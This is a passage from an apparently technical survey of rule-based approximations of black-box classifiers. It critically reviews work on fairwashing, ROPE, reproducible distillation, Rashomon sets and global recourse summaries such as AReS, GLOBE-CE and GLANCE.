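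Hinns and colleagues found that even an auditor with full access to the procedure often cannot detect cherry-picked explanations, because ordinary choices of method and settings change the explanations more than cherry-picking does. A supplier of MUSE has much the same freedom, since the weights, size limits and mining threshold all affect which rules appear. Hinns and colleagues recommend using standardised, reproducible procedures rather than trying to catch manipulation afterwards. For MUSE, this would mean fixing the settings before anyone sees the results.

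### Making an unfair model look fair

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, had already shown how a company could automate this kind of deception. They use "fairwashing" to mean promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. In their scenario, a company has to explain its decisions after a group of people complain about them.

Their algorithm, LaundryML, labels the complainants' cases with the black-box model and then searches for decision lists that minimise

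(1 − β) · (share of labels that differ from the model's) + β · unfairness + λ · (number of rules).

Unfairness here is the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the positive label. The weight β controls how much unfairness counts, and λ controls how much length counts. The black-box models were random forests. Aïvodji and colleagues generated 50 lists for each of 12 settings, discarded those with more than half the model's unfairness, and kept the most faithful of the rest.

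| Data | Groups compared | Model's unfairness | Decision list's unfairness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | men and women | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | black and white defendants | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

The reoffending list disagrees with the model in a quarter of cases, so an alert auditor might reject it. Explaining one decision at a time was easier for the company. The income data included rejected women whose neighbourhoods of similar cases showed unfair treatment. For each of them, LaundryML could find a list that gave her the same label as the model and showed no unfairness in her neighbourhood.

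In a follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) approximated models with logistic regression on four datasets. They could more than halve the unfairness while keeping fidelity above 92% for income, 96% for bank marketing, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit defaults. Fidelity was lowest for reoffending, where the models had by far the largest gaps between groups (0.24 to 0.28). The credit result means little, because the gap was only 0.02 to 0.03 to begin with.

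These approximations were about as faithful for people outside the group of complainants as for those in it. One matched a neural network's labels in 95% of cases and those of three other models in 93% to 95%. An auditor therefore can't rely on fidelity dropping when the approximation is tested on new people, or when the company updates its model, to reveal the manipulation.

An approximation with high fidelity can still mislead readers about how a model treats different groups. Suppose a model accepts 300 of 500 men and 220 of 500 women, a gap of 16 percentage points. An approximation that gives the same labels, except that it accepts 40 more women, has a fidelity of 96% but a gap of only 8 points.

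An approximation can also make a model look fairer when nobody intends to hide anything. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, analysed an approximation that makes errors at the same rates in both groups. Let T be the share of the model's positive cases that the approximation also labels positive, and F the share of the model's negative cases that it labels positive. If the model labels a share p of a group positive, the approximation labels a share F + (T − F)p positive. The gap between the two groups' positive rates is therefore multiplied by T − F. With T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, a gap of 16 percentage points becomes 12.8.

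Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing of an unfair model. This is too strong, because an imperfect approximation still reproduces the model's gap between groups exactly if its false positives and false negatives cancel out within each group. But the objectives of BETA and MUSE don't reward such cancellation.

Shamsabadi and colleagues also developed a detector that compares the approximation's errors in the two groups. In the example with 1,000 applicants, all 40 errors concern women, which would be a clear warning. The measured differences between groups were much larger in manipulated approximations than in unmanipulated ones. In a simulation, a company that knew about the detector and tried to evade it could not reduce the apparent gap below 10 percentage points.

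To run the detector, an auditor needs each person's group and the label the model gave them. Anyone with that information can calculate the model's own gap without an approximation, so the detector is better suited to exposing a dishonest supplier than to discovering an unfair model.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues more generally that examining a black-box model from outside may be a better route to accountability when the supplier and recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. For the bail classifier, an examiner could change the race in a defendant's record and see whether the label changes. This would detect direct use of race, but detecting discrimination through correlated features requires comparing outcomes between groups.

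### Rudin's case for replacing the black box

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should use interpretable models instead of approximating black-box ones. A completely faithful approximation would equal the original model and make it unnecessary, so any approximation used to explain a model that is still needed must be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has reason to distrust both the approximation and the model. Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

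The first step needs a qualification, because the two-feature example shows that an approximation can match every label in the population without being the same function. But this strengthens the case for replacing B. If E matches B in every case, people could use E, which relies on the acceptable feature, without losing accuracy.

The bail study comes close to this situation. Approximation 3 disagrees with the classifier in 1.8% of cases, so its accuracy is at most 1.8 points lower, which puts it at about 81.5% or higher. Its rules are readable and don't mention race or gender. A court that received it as a misleading explanation of the biased classifier could use it in place of that classifier, but would still have to check whether features correlated with race or gender lead to unequal treatment.

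However, an approximation may not be the best replacement for a black box. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found that approximations of regression networks could match the networks closely and still lose their accuracy advantage over simpler models. In several cases, the approximations did worse than linear models trained directly on the data. Anyone who wants to replace a black box should therefore also train a readable model on the true outcomes, as IDS does.

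Whether it is practical to replace a black-box model with a readable one depends mainly on how much accuracy is lost. Rudin argues that the loss is often negligible for structured data with meaningful features. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicts reoffending about equally well on data from Florida. Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect similar results elsewhere. Many datasets allow many different models with almost the same accuracy, and a larger, more varied set of such models is more likely to include a readable one. The argument is plausible but not a proof, and it doesn't provide a way to find the readable model.

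Rudin considers a rule that would ban black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require suppliers to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

Critics reply that readable models are often not accurate enough. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* points out that many real problems have no adequate readable model, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average. This is a good objection to a general ban on black boxes, but not to Rudin's proposed rule, which applies only when accuracy is equal.

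*No silver bullet* argues that "interpretable" has no rigorous definition and that even decision trees, lists and sets need further explanation. The hidden negations in decision lists and the tie-breaking in decision sets support the second claim. Still, unlike a reader of an approximation, a reader who misunderstands a readable model can go back to the rules that actually produce the decision.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that approximations are inexact but argue that they can still be useful, as idealised models that are literally false are to scientists. They cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when the system highlighted parts of the X-ray. This is weak evidence about decision sets, because a radiologist can judge the highlighted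 area independently, while someone reading a rule about defendants has no comparable way to check whether the model follows it.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares approximations with human experts' explanations of their own judgements. The experts' explanations may be unreliable too, but people value them and have developed ways to manage their biases. The paper recommends validating explanations of models in a similar way. The bail study shows that this validation would have to include more than fidelity, since all three approximations had fidelity above 97%.

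Recent theory gives Rudin partial support. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways the model could otherwise have labeled a random sample of cases. They prove that several popular explanations of single predictions are uninformative when the model may be arbitrarily complex, but informative when it is known to be simple. For example, a rule that explains one prediction of a decision tree is informative only if there is a limit on the tree's depth.

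Their theorems concern local explanations, but a similar problem affects global ones. A fidelity of 98% means that the approximation and the model disagree on 2% of defendants, without showing which ones. A sufficiently complex model could give any labels to a particular handful of defendants and still agree with the approximation in 98% of cases. The fidelity figure is useful to someone who wants to know about defendants on average, but it doesn't establish that the approximation matches the model for any one of them.

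In *Hybrid Predictive Model*, Wang and Lin (2019) propose a compromise for problems where a black box is more accurate overall. Readable rules determine the output for every case they cover, and the black box handles the rest. Training balances accuracy, the simplicity of the rules and the share of cases they cover. The rules explain their own decisions exactly because they produce them, but the remaining cases are as opaque as before.

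## Approximations that stay faithful when the data change, 2020

BETA and MUSE calculate fidelity from recorded cases, so a fidelity of 85% applies only to the population that supplied those cases. A hospital that adopts another hospital's model may have older patients or more smokers, and the approximation could be much less faithful there. Eshbaugh measured a fall in fidelity for a neural network that predicts Californian house prices. A linear approximation trained on the middle 80% of incomes had a fidelity of only 0.289 (1 is a perfect match) on the lowest-income tenth, though its fidelity held up on the highest-income tenth.

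Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, introduced ROPE (RObust Post hoc Explanations) to prevent fidelity from falling when the data change. They return to the example of the model that uses x₂ and the approximation that uses x₁, where the two features are always equal. If the features become independent, fidelity drops from 100% to 50%.

### The worst of many populations

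Let B be the black-box model, E an approximation and ℓ the loss, which is 1 if their labels differ and 0 if they match. An ordinary approximation minimises the average of ℓ(E(x), B(x)) over one population p. ROPE also considers populations in which every case has moved by the same amount δ, for example because everyone is two years older. If Δ is the set of permitted shifts, the goal is to minimise the loss in the worst of these populations:

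max over δ in Δ of [average over p of ℓ(E(x + δ), B(x + δ))].

This maximum is hard to calculate, so ROPE minimises an upper bound, which swaps the maximum and the average:

average over p of [max over δ in Δ of ℓ(E(x + δ), B(x + δ))].

It is an upper bound because it lets each case move in its own worst direction. Suppose the shared value of x₁ and x₂ follows a standard normal distribution, and a shift can change one feature by at most 0.5. Raising x₂ by 0.5 in every case makes E and B disagree when the original value was between −0.5 and 0, which is 19% of cases. If each case can move separately, E and B can also disagree when the value was between 0 and 0.5, so the bound is 38%. An approximation that used x₂ would have zero disagreement with B on both measures.

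The bound is stricter than the original goal, but it also covers more populations. It limits the error in any population produced by moving each case separately by a permitted amount. This helps because real populations seldom differ by a uniform shift.

### Small changes to a few features

People often ask what a model would do if one or two features, such as a defendant's race, changed. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore wanted Δ to contain changes to at most s₀ features, each by at most δ_max. Such a set is hard to optimise over, so they replaced the limit on the number of features with a limit on the total change, Σ|δᵢ| ≤ s₀.

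They state that the new set contains the old one, but this holds only if δ_max is at most 1. With s₀ = 1 and δ_max = 2, changing one feature by 2 satisfies the old definition but violates the new one. If δ_max is small, the new set is far too large. For example, with s₀ = 2 and δ_max = 0.1, 20 features can change at once. Limiting the total change to s₀·δ_max would fix both problems.

### What a small worst-case error guarantees

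If the bound above is at most ε, ROPE's approximation must also respond to single features in roughly the same way as the model. Let x′ be case x after one feature has changed by at most δ_max. Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that, on average, the effect of this change on E differs from its effect on B by at most 2ε. The proof uses the triangle inequality:

|(E(x′) − E(x)) − (B(x′) − B(x))| ≤ |E(x′) − B(x′)| + |E(x) − B(x)|,

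and each term on the right averages at most ε. The result is for numerical outputs, but it also works for two labels written as 0 and 1.

This solves part of the problem of correlated features, because an approximation that relies on the wrong feature can no longer have a small error. It also helps when the prohibited feature seldom matters in the recorded data. In the earlier example, 5% of defendants belonged to a minority and race changed the label of 40% of them, so an approximation that ignored race could reach 98% fidelity. Suppose race would also change the label of 40% of the other defendants. If Δ includes changes of race, the approximation's worst-case error is at least 40%, because it gives both versions of such a defendant the same label while the model gives them different ones.

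The proposition does not cover larger changes or discrimination through proxies such as postcodes. The guarantee is also uninformative unless ε is small. In the experiments below, ROPE's single decision set matched a bail model in 64% of the original cases, so ε was at least 0.36 and the limit on the difference was at least 0.72. An approximation could ignore a feature that changes the model's label in 70% of cases and still satisfy that limit.

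### Sampled perturbations and a missed check

For linear approximations, ROPE uses adversarial training: it repeatedly estimates the most damaging permitted change to a case, then adjusts the coefficients to reduce the error there. A decision set has no coefficients to adjust gradually. ROPE instead draws k random perturbations and chooses at most α rules to maximise

λ · coverage − disagreement.

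A case adds to a rule's disagreement if it satisfies the rule's condition and the model gives a different label to at least one of its k perturbed copies. (The printed formula has "if … then" instead of "and", which would also count cases that the rule does not cover.)

This objective drops MUSE's penalties for overlap and predicates, and its rules have no subspace descriptors. Lakkaraju and colleagues set λ to 5, so a rule gains more from covering a new case than it loses by mislabelling it. Unlike MUSE's objective, this one is submodular, and its only constraint is on size, so the guarantee of about 1/4 is valid here. The guarantee is still weak because of the large added constant.

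More seriously, ROPE checks a rule's condition only on the original case, not on the perturbed copies. In the two-feature example, "x₁ ≥ 0" and "x₂ ≥ 0" hold for exactly the same original cases, so rules with these conditions get the same score. The decision set version therefore cannot solve the example that motivated ROPE. It instead favours rules whose cases lie far from the model's decision boundary, where small changes do not alter the label.

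The proof of submodularity does not need this shortcut, although Lakkaraju and colleagues say the shortcut makes it possible. If ROPE also checked the condition on each perturbed copy, every rule would still add a fixed amount of disagreement, whatever other rules were in the set. The rule "if x₂ ≥ 0, then 1" would then have no disagreement, while the x₁ version could be wrong about a perturbed copy in up to 38% of cases.

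Random sampling can also miss the change that matters. Suppose the data have 37 features, as in the earlier bail study, and each perturbation changes one of them at random. Twenty perturbations per defendant would then leave race unchanged in every copy for 58% of defendants.

### Moving to another state, district or county

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on three datasets, each with two subgroups: about 31,000 defendants from two states, 19,000 school students from two districts and 22,000 patients from two California counties. The models predicted new crimes, on-time graduation and diabetes. The researchers fitted each approximation to one subgroup and measured fidelity on both.

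They compared ROPE with MUSE, LIME and SHAP, a local method that divides each prediction among the features. For LIME and SHAP, they chose several representative cases and applied the local model of the nearest representative to every other case. They tested versions of ROPE that fit a single approximation and versions that first cluster the cases and then fit a separate approximation to each cluster. The table shows percentage fidelity to a five-layer neural network, first in the original subgroup and then in the new one.

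| Approximation | Bail | Students | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 75 → 59 | 66 → 51 | 79 → 61 |
| LIME | 79 → 64 | 68 → 57 | 81 → 69 |
| SHAP | 76 → 66 | 67 → 59 | 83 → 68 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 61 → 59 | 57 → 57 | 70 → 68 |
| ROPE, one decision set | 64 → 61 | 65 → 63 | 73 → 69 |
| ROPE, logistic regression per cluster | 79 → 74 | 70 → 69 | 82 → 76 |
| ROPE, decision set per cluster | 82 → 77 | 73 → 71 | 84 → 78 |

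MUSE lost the most fidelity on all three datasets. On the student data, its fidelity fell to 51%. As a baseline, always predicting the model's more common label would match the model in at least half the cases.

ROPE's single decision set was 1 to 11 points less faithful than MUSE in the original subgroup and 2 to 12 points more faithful in the new one. When the black box was a support vector machine, it stayed within two points of MUSE in the original subgroup and was 17 or 18 points more faithful in the new one.

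Lakkaraju and colleagues conclude that ROPE gains robustness without sacrificing fidelity on the original data. For the neural network, this is true only of the clustered versions, which are harder to read as a whole. A reader has to find the cluster centre nearest to a patient to know which decision set applies. The researchers did not fit clustered decision sets without perturbations, so the clustering may explain some of the advantage.

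Tests on artificial data gave a similar ranking. Lakkaraju and colleagues generated 5,000 cases with two to ten features, trained a network and then changed the correlations, means or variances of the features. When correlations changed, ROPE lost less than 10% of its fidelity and MUSE lost the most. LIME and SHAP came closer to ROPE when means or variances changed. The researchers assigned the training labels at random, so there was no real pattern to learn. The results may not apply to models that have learned one.

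### Recovering a model whose rules are known

Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested "black boxes" that were readable, so they could compare rules and features as well as labels. They trained a decision set on one state's defendants, approximated it using the other state's defendants, and counted the rules and features shared by the original and the approximation. They repeated the test with a model made up of several decision sets, one per cluster.

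| Approximation | One decision set: rules shared | Features shared | Several decision sets: rules shared | Features shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 4.39 | 11.81 | 4.42 | 9.23 |
| ROPE, one decision set | 6.23 | 15.87 | 4.78 | 11.23 |
| ROPE, decision set per cluster | 6.25 | 16.18 | 7.09 | 16.78 |

ROPE's coefficients were also closer to those of a logistic regression model, at a distance of 2.69, compared with 4.28 for SHAP and 4.37 for LIME.

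This is more direct evidence than fidelity that ROPE describes how a model works. But the paper does not report how many rules each decision set contained, and a longer set has more chances to match. The perturbations may not explain the result either, because the missed check prevents ROPE from distinguishing conditions that cover the same cases.

### Asking the model about people who cannot exist

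ROPE has to run the black-box model on every perturbed copy. With 22,000 patients and 100 perturbations each, this takes 2.2 million extra queries. Many of them may describe impossible patients. For example, adding 1 to a yes/no feature that is already 1 gives 2, which has no meaning.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured how often random changes produce physically impossible cases. When he added noise to five numerical features in census records, about 73% of the results broke physical constraints, mostly because capital gains or losses became negative. Preserving the correlations between features did not help. The rate depends heavily on which features are changed, and with LIME's own sampler and a different set of features, only 0.2% of the artificial cases were physically impossible.

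Some unrealistic cases are useful, such as those with x₁ ≠ x₂ in the two-feature example, but an approximation that has to match the model on impossible cases may become less faithful on real ones. *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) instead builds each rule from the smallest box of feature values that contains the relevant training cases, so no rule extends beyond the observed range. Someone from a new population may then satisfy no rule, in which case the approximation makes no prediction.

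ROPE's user must also choose the size of the shift, and Lakkaraju and colleagues report neither the values they used nor the number of perturbations. The same δ_max applies to every feature, so its effect depends on the feature's units. A limit of 1 can turn a non-smoker into a smoker, but can only make someone one year older unless the user rescales age first.

### Would the same rules appear again?

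An approximation of the same model can also change from one sample to another. *Approximation Trees* (2018) warned that a tree imitating a model may depend more on the sample than on the model.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this by adding a little noise to artificial data and refitting each approximation. ROPE's original and refitted approximations were 18% to 21% more similar to each other than those of the other methods. The paper does not give the underlying similarity scores, so ROPE's approximations may still have changed a lot.

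In *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) give clearer figures for rule lists. They trained a random forest on mammography data and imitated the fixed forest 100 times, each time starting with 1,000 new artificial cases. The most common list appeared in only 21% of runs. Another list, found in 19%, had the same conditions in a different order, so a comparison that ignored order would have counted the two as the same. On a second breast cancer dataset, the most common list appeared in 33% of runs.

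More data can fix much of this. Suppose one approximation has an average loss lower than another's by d, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference in loss from case to case. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the better one will win again in 95% of new samples if the sample size n satisfies

n > 2 · 1.645² · σ² / d².

For example, if one rule set matches the model where the other fails in 6% of cases, and the reverse happens in 5%, then d is 0.01, σ² is about 0.11, and n must be about 6,000. If the difference in fidelity were a tenth as large, n would need to be about 600,000. MUSE learns only from recorded cases, so the 33,000 records in the depression dataset would be enough for the first comparison but not the second.

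Zhou and colleagues used this test with a stricter correction for many competing candidates and samples of up to 100,000 artificial cases. This raised the share of the most common list to 94% on the mammography data and 100% on the second dataset. As with ROPE, the drawback is that the model has to label many artificial patients.

*MOSS* (2025) measures stability as the average share of rules that two rule sets have in common after small changes to the data. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) instead checks whether two trees divide the cases into the same groups. In the two-feature example, replacing "x₁ ≥ 0" with "x₂ ≥ 0" would count as a complete change on the first measure and no change on the second. A reader who wants to know whether a model uses race therefore needs the first measure.

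### Many faithful answers for one model

Even stable rules can be just one of many equally faithful descriptions. Burger kept a random forest fixed and explained 250 of its predictions with local linear models, varying only how he sampled nearby cases. Shuffling feature values changed the most important feature in 16% to 20% of the explanations but barely affected the average error on held-out cases.

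In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) similarly found that global approximations can match a forest's labels without matching its structure. They compared 12 methods on 67 datasets and 11 simulations. In one simulation, the label depended on whether exactly one of two features was present. RuleFit, which combines rules with linear terms, matched the forest's labels best there, but it used considerably different features from the forest.

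There can be a huge number of alternatives. For the COMPAS data on reoffending, *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) counted about 10¹² trees that scored within 15% of the best one on a combination of error and size. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis, 2024) introduced algorithms that list or sample near-optimal rule sets. On the same data, it found rule sets with similar accuracy but very different gaps between racial groups.

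Both papers used true labels, but an analyst could run Ciaperoni and colleagues' algorithms on a black-box model's labels to see how much the model's faithful approximations vary. Aïvodji and colleagues propose a related check for fairness, which calculates the lowest and highest unfairness among all approximations above a chosen fidelity. If the range is wide, a supplier can choose an approximation that makes the model look fairer without losing much fidelity.

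## Rule summaries of how to change a model's decision, 2020 to 2024

The decision sets described so far show which label a model gives. A rejected loan applicant would find it more useful to know what would have to change for the model to approve the loan. A recourse is a change to a person's features that turns an unfavourable label into a favourable one. For example, if a model rejects an applicant with low savings and no guarantor but would approve the same applicant with a guarantor, finding a guarantor is a recourse.

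By 2020, several methods could find a recourse for one person at a time. In *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020) point out that these methods help people after a lender has started using a model, but don't help the lender check beforehand whether some groups would have to change more than others to reverse a denial. Their method, AReS (Actionable Recourse Summaries), adapts the two-level decision set to compare groups in this way.

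### Rules that pair a condition with a change

Each rule in AReS is a triple (q, c, c′). The subgroup descriptor q and the inner condition c work as they do in MUSE. The third part, c′, gives the changed condition in place of a label, and must mention the same features as c, with at least one different value. When a person satisfies several rules, AReS uses the one most likely to succeed.

One published summary describes a neural network that scores loan applicants. Under one of its rules, unmarried women who do not own a house should marry and own one. This is poor advice, but it shows a lender that marital status may affect the model's decisions. The rule also assumes that marrying would leave every other feature unchanged. Rawal and Lakkaraju acknowledge that using recourses in the real world requires causal assumptions of this kind, which may be false.

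Users choose which groups to compare by naming features, as in MUSE. The comparison is easier to interpret than in MUSE because readers can compare how hard each group's recourses are to carry out and how often they succeed, even if the rules mention different features.

### Two groups of loan applicants

Suppose a model rejects 100 local workers and 100 foreign workers. A loan manager names "foreign worker", and gets this summary:

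- If foreign worker = no:
  - if savings = low and guarantor = no, then savings = low and guarantor = yes.
- If foreign worker = yes:
  - if savings = low and guarantor = no, then savings = high and guarantor = yes.

Each rule covers 80 people. The first works for 76 of them and the second for 60. Changing either feature costs 1.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect recourse | Σᵢ people whom rule i covers but whom the model would still reject after the change | 4 + 20 = 24 |
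| Cover | rejected people who satisfy at least one rule | 160 |
| Feature cost | Σᵢ cost of the features that rule i changes | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Feature change | Σᵢ size of the changes in rule i, in categories or bins | 1 + 2 = 3 |

AReS maximises a weighted sum that rewards cover and penalises the other three, with the usual constants added to keep every term nonnegative. It controls readability only through limits, which were 20 rules, 7 predicates and 10 descriptors in the experiments. With equal weights and without the constants, this summary scores 160 − 24 − 3 − 3 = 130.

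Now suppose that a guarantor alone would work for 59 of the 80 foreign workers. A summary with this one-change rule scores 160 − 25 − 2 − 2 = 131, so AReS selects it. But if there were ten times as many people in every category, the original summary would score 1,354 and the new one 1,346, so AReS would select the original. The manager would then read that foreign workers need two changes where local workers need one, although 590 of the 800 foreign workers could get the loan with one. A guarantor alone works for 95% of the local workers whom the rule covers and 74% of the foreign workers.

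The two cost terms grow with the number of rules, while the error term grows with the number of people, so costs matter less in a larger dataset. The same is true of the size and length terms in IDS.

The costs are also uncertain. AReS can estimate them by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to experts' answers about which of two features is harder to change. If βᵢ is the cost of feature i, the probability that an expert calls i harder than j is e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ). This probability depends only on the difference between the costs, so the comparisons alone don't determine whether two easy changes are a smaller burden than one hard change. For example, costs of 1, 1 and 3 fit the answers exactly as well as 11, 11 and 13, but changing both easy features has a lower total cost than changing the hard one in the first case (2 against 3) and a higher one in the second (22 against 13).

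AReS uses the same search algorithm as MUSE, and the guarantee of at least 3/16 of the best score fails for one of the same reasons, which is that the limit on descriptors is not a matroid. Rawal and Lakkaraju use the guarantee to derive a ceiling on the share of people who get an incorrect recourse. Even if the guarantee held, that ceiling would be 13/16, or 81%.

### First results

Rawal and Lakkaraju tested AReS on 7,214 defendants from the COMPAS data, 1,000 German loan applicants and 18,876 defendants from a bail dataset. They compared it with methods that find recourses for individuals. The table shows the success rate, the share of rejected or high-risk people whose label would change if they followed the advice. The second figure in each cell is the rate for the best competing method.

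| Model | COMPAS | German credit | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, three layers | 99.4%, 99.4% | 78.2%, 50.3% | 96.8%, 92.2% |
| Random forest | 72.4%, 65.9% | 39.9%, 31.3% | 97.1%, 92.4% |
| Logistic regression | 99.5%, 100% | 99.6%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

AReS also had the lowest average cost in every case, and its success rate levelled off at about 10 to 15 rules. Surprisingly, a short summary did better than methods that could tailor advice to each person, perhaps partly because most of the competing methods were weak on these models. Two of them were designed for linear models and had to approximate the neural network and the forest first. The researchers also drew the experts' comparisons at random, so the low costs show that the search can minimise given costs, not that real people would find the advice easy to follow.

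### Can readers recognise a biased model?

In the first user study, the black box was itself a two-level recourse set, and it required people who were not white to change twice as many features as white people. AReS recovered it exactly. One group of participants saw this summary, with race in the descriptors, and another saw averages of individual recourses. A further 36 people took part in similar studies of a neural network and a logistic regression model that the researchers had made biased. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

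| Model | AReS: saw bias | AReS: described it correctly | Averages: saw bias | Averages: described it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recourse set | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Neural network | 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Logistic regression | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The first comparison favors AReS because the model had exactly the form that AReS produces. The neural network is a fairer test, and AReS also did better there, though with only nine people per group. As in the earlier bail study, no participants saw an unbiased model for comparison. The correct descriptions are better evidence than the yes-or-no answers because a participant could not produce them just by being suspicious.

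Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that AReS can hide real biases, especially against small groups, or report biases that do not exist. They recommend running it several times with different settings and candidate rules, printing each rule's success rate, and investigating further before acting on an apparent bias.

### Why the search was slow

In *Global Counterfactual Explanations*, Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2022) wrote their own version of AReS and found that its main problem was the pool of candidate rules. Each rule combines three conditions mined by Apriori, so 100 conditions give up to a million combinations, compared with 20,000 for BETA. Many are invalid because c and c′ must mention the same features, but the search still has to check them.

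The pool also limits the result, because no summary can help a person for whom no candidate works. On the German data, Ley and colleagues mined 119,708 valid rules in 40 seconds, and 84% of the rejected applicants had at least one rule that worked for them. Evaluating all the rules took 300 seconds, but the rules evaluated in the first five seconds were enough to reach 84%. When the researchers instead raised Apriori's minimum frequency to get an equally small pool, its rules worked for only 27%.

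To keep the original search manageable, they had to set the minimum share of applicants who meet a condition far above the 1% that Rawal and Lakkaraju used. In the full runs, it was 30% for the German applicants and about 32% for those in HELOC, a dataset on home-equity loans with 23 numerical features. The higher minimum affects numerical features most. AReS divides each into bins, here ten of equal width, and a rule that changes one feature needs two bins that meet the minimum, one to start from and one to move to. At 32%, no feature can have more than three such bins. Wider bins would hold more applicants, but moving between them would require unrealistically large changes, and narrower bins would slow the mining.

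Their faster version, Fast AReS, changes how the pool is built:

- It discards conditions that no other condition can pair with, or mines the changed conditions separately for each pair of "if" conditions.
- It evaluates only a few thousand candidates.
- It passes the most successful ones to the final search.

Fast AReS reached success rates within five minutes that had taken the original AReS 45 minutes on the German data and over 18 hours on HELOC. The original was this slow even though Ley and colleagues had simplified its search by leaving out the repeated rounds and the exchanges that drop several rules at once. They also set the cost weights to zero, so these tests measure how quickly each version finds recourses that work, regardless of their cost.

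### Directions instead of fixed changes

A fixed change has to be large enough for the people furthest from approval, which makes it harder than necessary for everyone else. *GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) fixes only the direction of change, such as two units of extra savings for each unit less debt. Each person moves along it just far enough to change the label, from x to x + kδ, where δ is the direction and k differs from person to person. GLOBE-CE tries many random directions of equal difficulty, keeps the one that works for the most people, and then finds the smallest k for each person.

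The table gives each method's success rate, average cost and computing time when used to explain a neural network. Moving one category or one bin has a cost of 1.

| Data | AReS | Fast AReS | GLOBE-CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 51%, 2.3, 101 s | 64%, 1.5, 32 s | 66%, 1.5, 7 s |
| German credit | 73%, 1.6, 2,712 s | 72%, 1.4, 13 s | 85%, 1.2, 2 s |
| Credit card defaults | 7%, 1.0, 7,984 s | 99.8%, 4.2, 37 s | 98.5%, 1.3, 4 s |
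| HELOC | 5%, 1.0, 9,999 s | 52%, 5.5, 109 s | 93%, 4.3, 5 s |

The low average costs for AReS on the last two datasets are misleading because they cover only the people for whom the advice works, who are likely to be the closest to approval.

On the credit card data, Fast AReS raised the success rate from 7% to 99.8% while still using rules, so poor candidates were a bigger obstacle than the two-level format. But its recourses required about three times as much change as those of GLOBE-CE, which helped almost as many people. Ley and colleagues argue that recourses requiring more change than necessary make comparisons between groups unreliable. If a method finds a small change that works for one group but misses an equally small one for another, it reports a bias that the model does not have.

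They also ran a user study in which 16 people's answers counted, eight for each method. In the first task, both groups saw the same rules:

- Rejected men needed a job and property (cost 2) or healthcare (cost 1).
- Rejected women needed a job, property and savings (cost 3) or healthcare (cost 1).

The average cost was higher for men, at 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 compared with 1.2 for women, although the rules look worse for women. This is because 90% of the men needed the higher-cost change and 90% of the women needed the lower-cost one. Only the GLOBE-CE version printed the costs and percentages beside the rules. Seven of the eight readers in each group saw a bias. All seven in the GLOBE-CE group described it correctly, and none in the AReS group did.

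This is evidence for adding those numbers to AReS summaries, which anyone could do, rather than for replacing rules with directions. The AReS readers also had a valid reason for their view, because a woman without a job, property or savings did need one more change than a man in the same position. Whether the bias is that extra change or the higher average recourse cost for men depends on what the reader means by fair treatment.

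The second task is better evidence for GLOBE-CE itself. Ley and colleagues built a model that made recourse harder for an artificial group of foreign workers. Five of the eight GLOBE-CE readers noticed the bias, and four described it correctly. One AReS reader noticed it, and none described it.

### People whom no rule helps

Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2024), in *GLANCE*, note that AReS may leave part of the population without recourse. Their tree-based method, T-GLANCE, divides people into groups by features that the user can choose and assigns each group a single change, so everyone is assigned a change. The table shows success rates and average costs for a neural network when each method could use at most four changes.

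| Data | Fast AReS | GLOBE-CE | T-GLANCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12%, 1.0 | 99.9%, 4.2 | 100%, 4.4 |
| COMPAS | 55%, 1.2 | 100%, 4.5 | 99.5%, 2.6 |
| Credit card defaults | 19%, 1.0 | 77%, 5.1 | 100%, 1.5 |
| German credit | 52%, 1.0 | 93%, 2.0 | 97%, 1.6 |
| HELOC | 12%, 1.0 | 43%, 11.8 | 99.8%, 10.9 |

Fast AReS usually took 150 to 400 seconds, GLOBE-CE less than 20 and T-GLANCE less than 300. Fast AReS never exceeded about 75% on any model tested. The limit of four changes disadvantages a method designed to return up to 20 rules, each for a narrowly defined group, and probably explains much of the fall from 99.8% to 19% on the credit card data. GLOBE-CE also did much worse on HELOC here than in its developers' own tests, so these figures depend on the test as well as the method.

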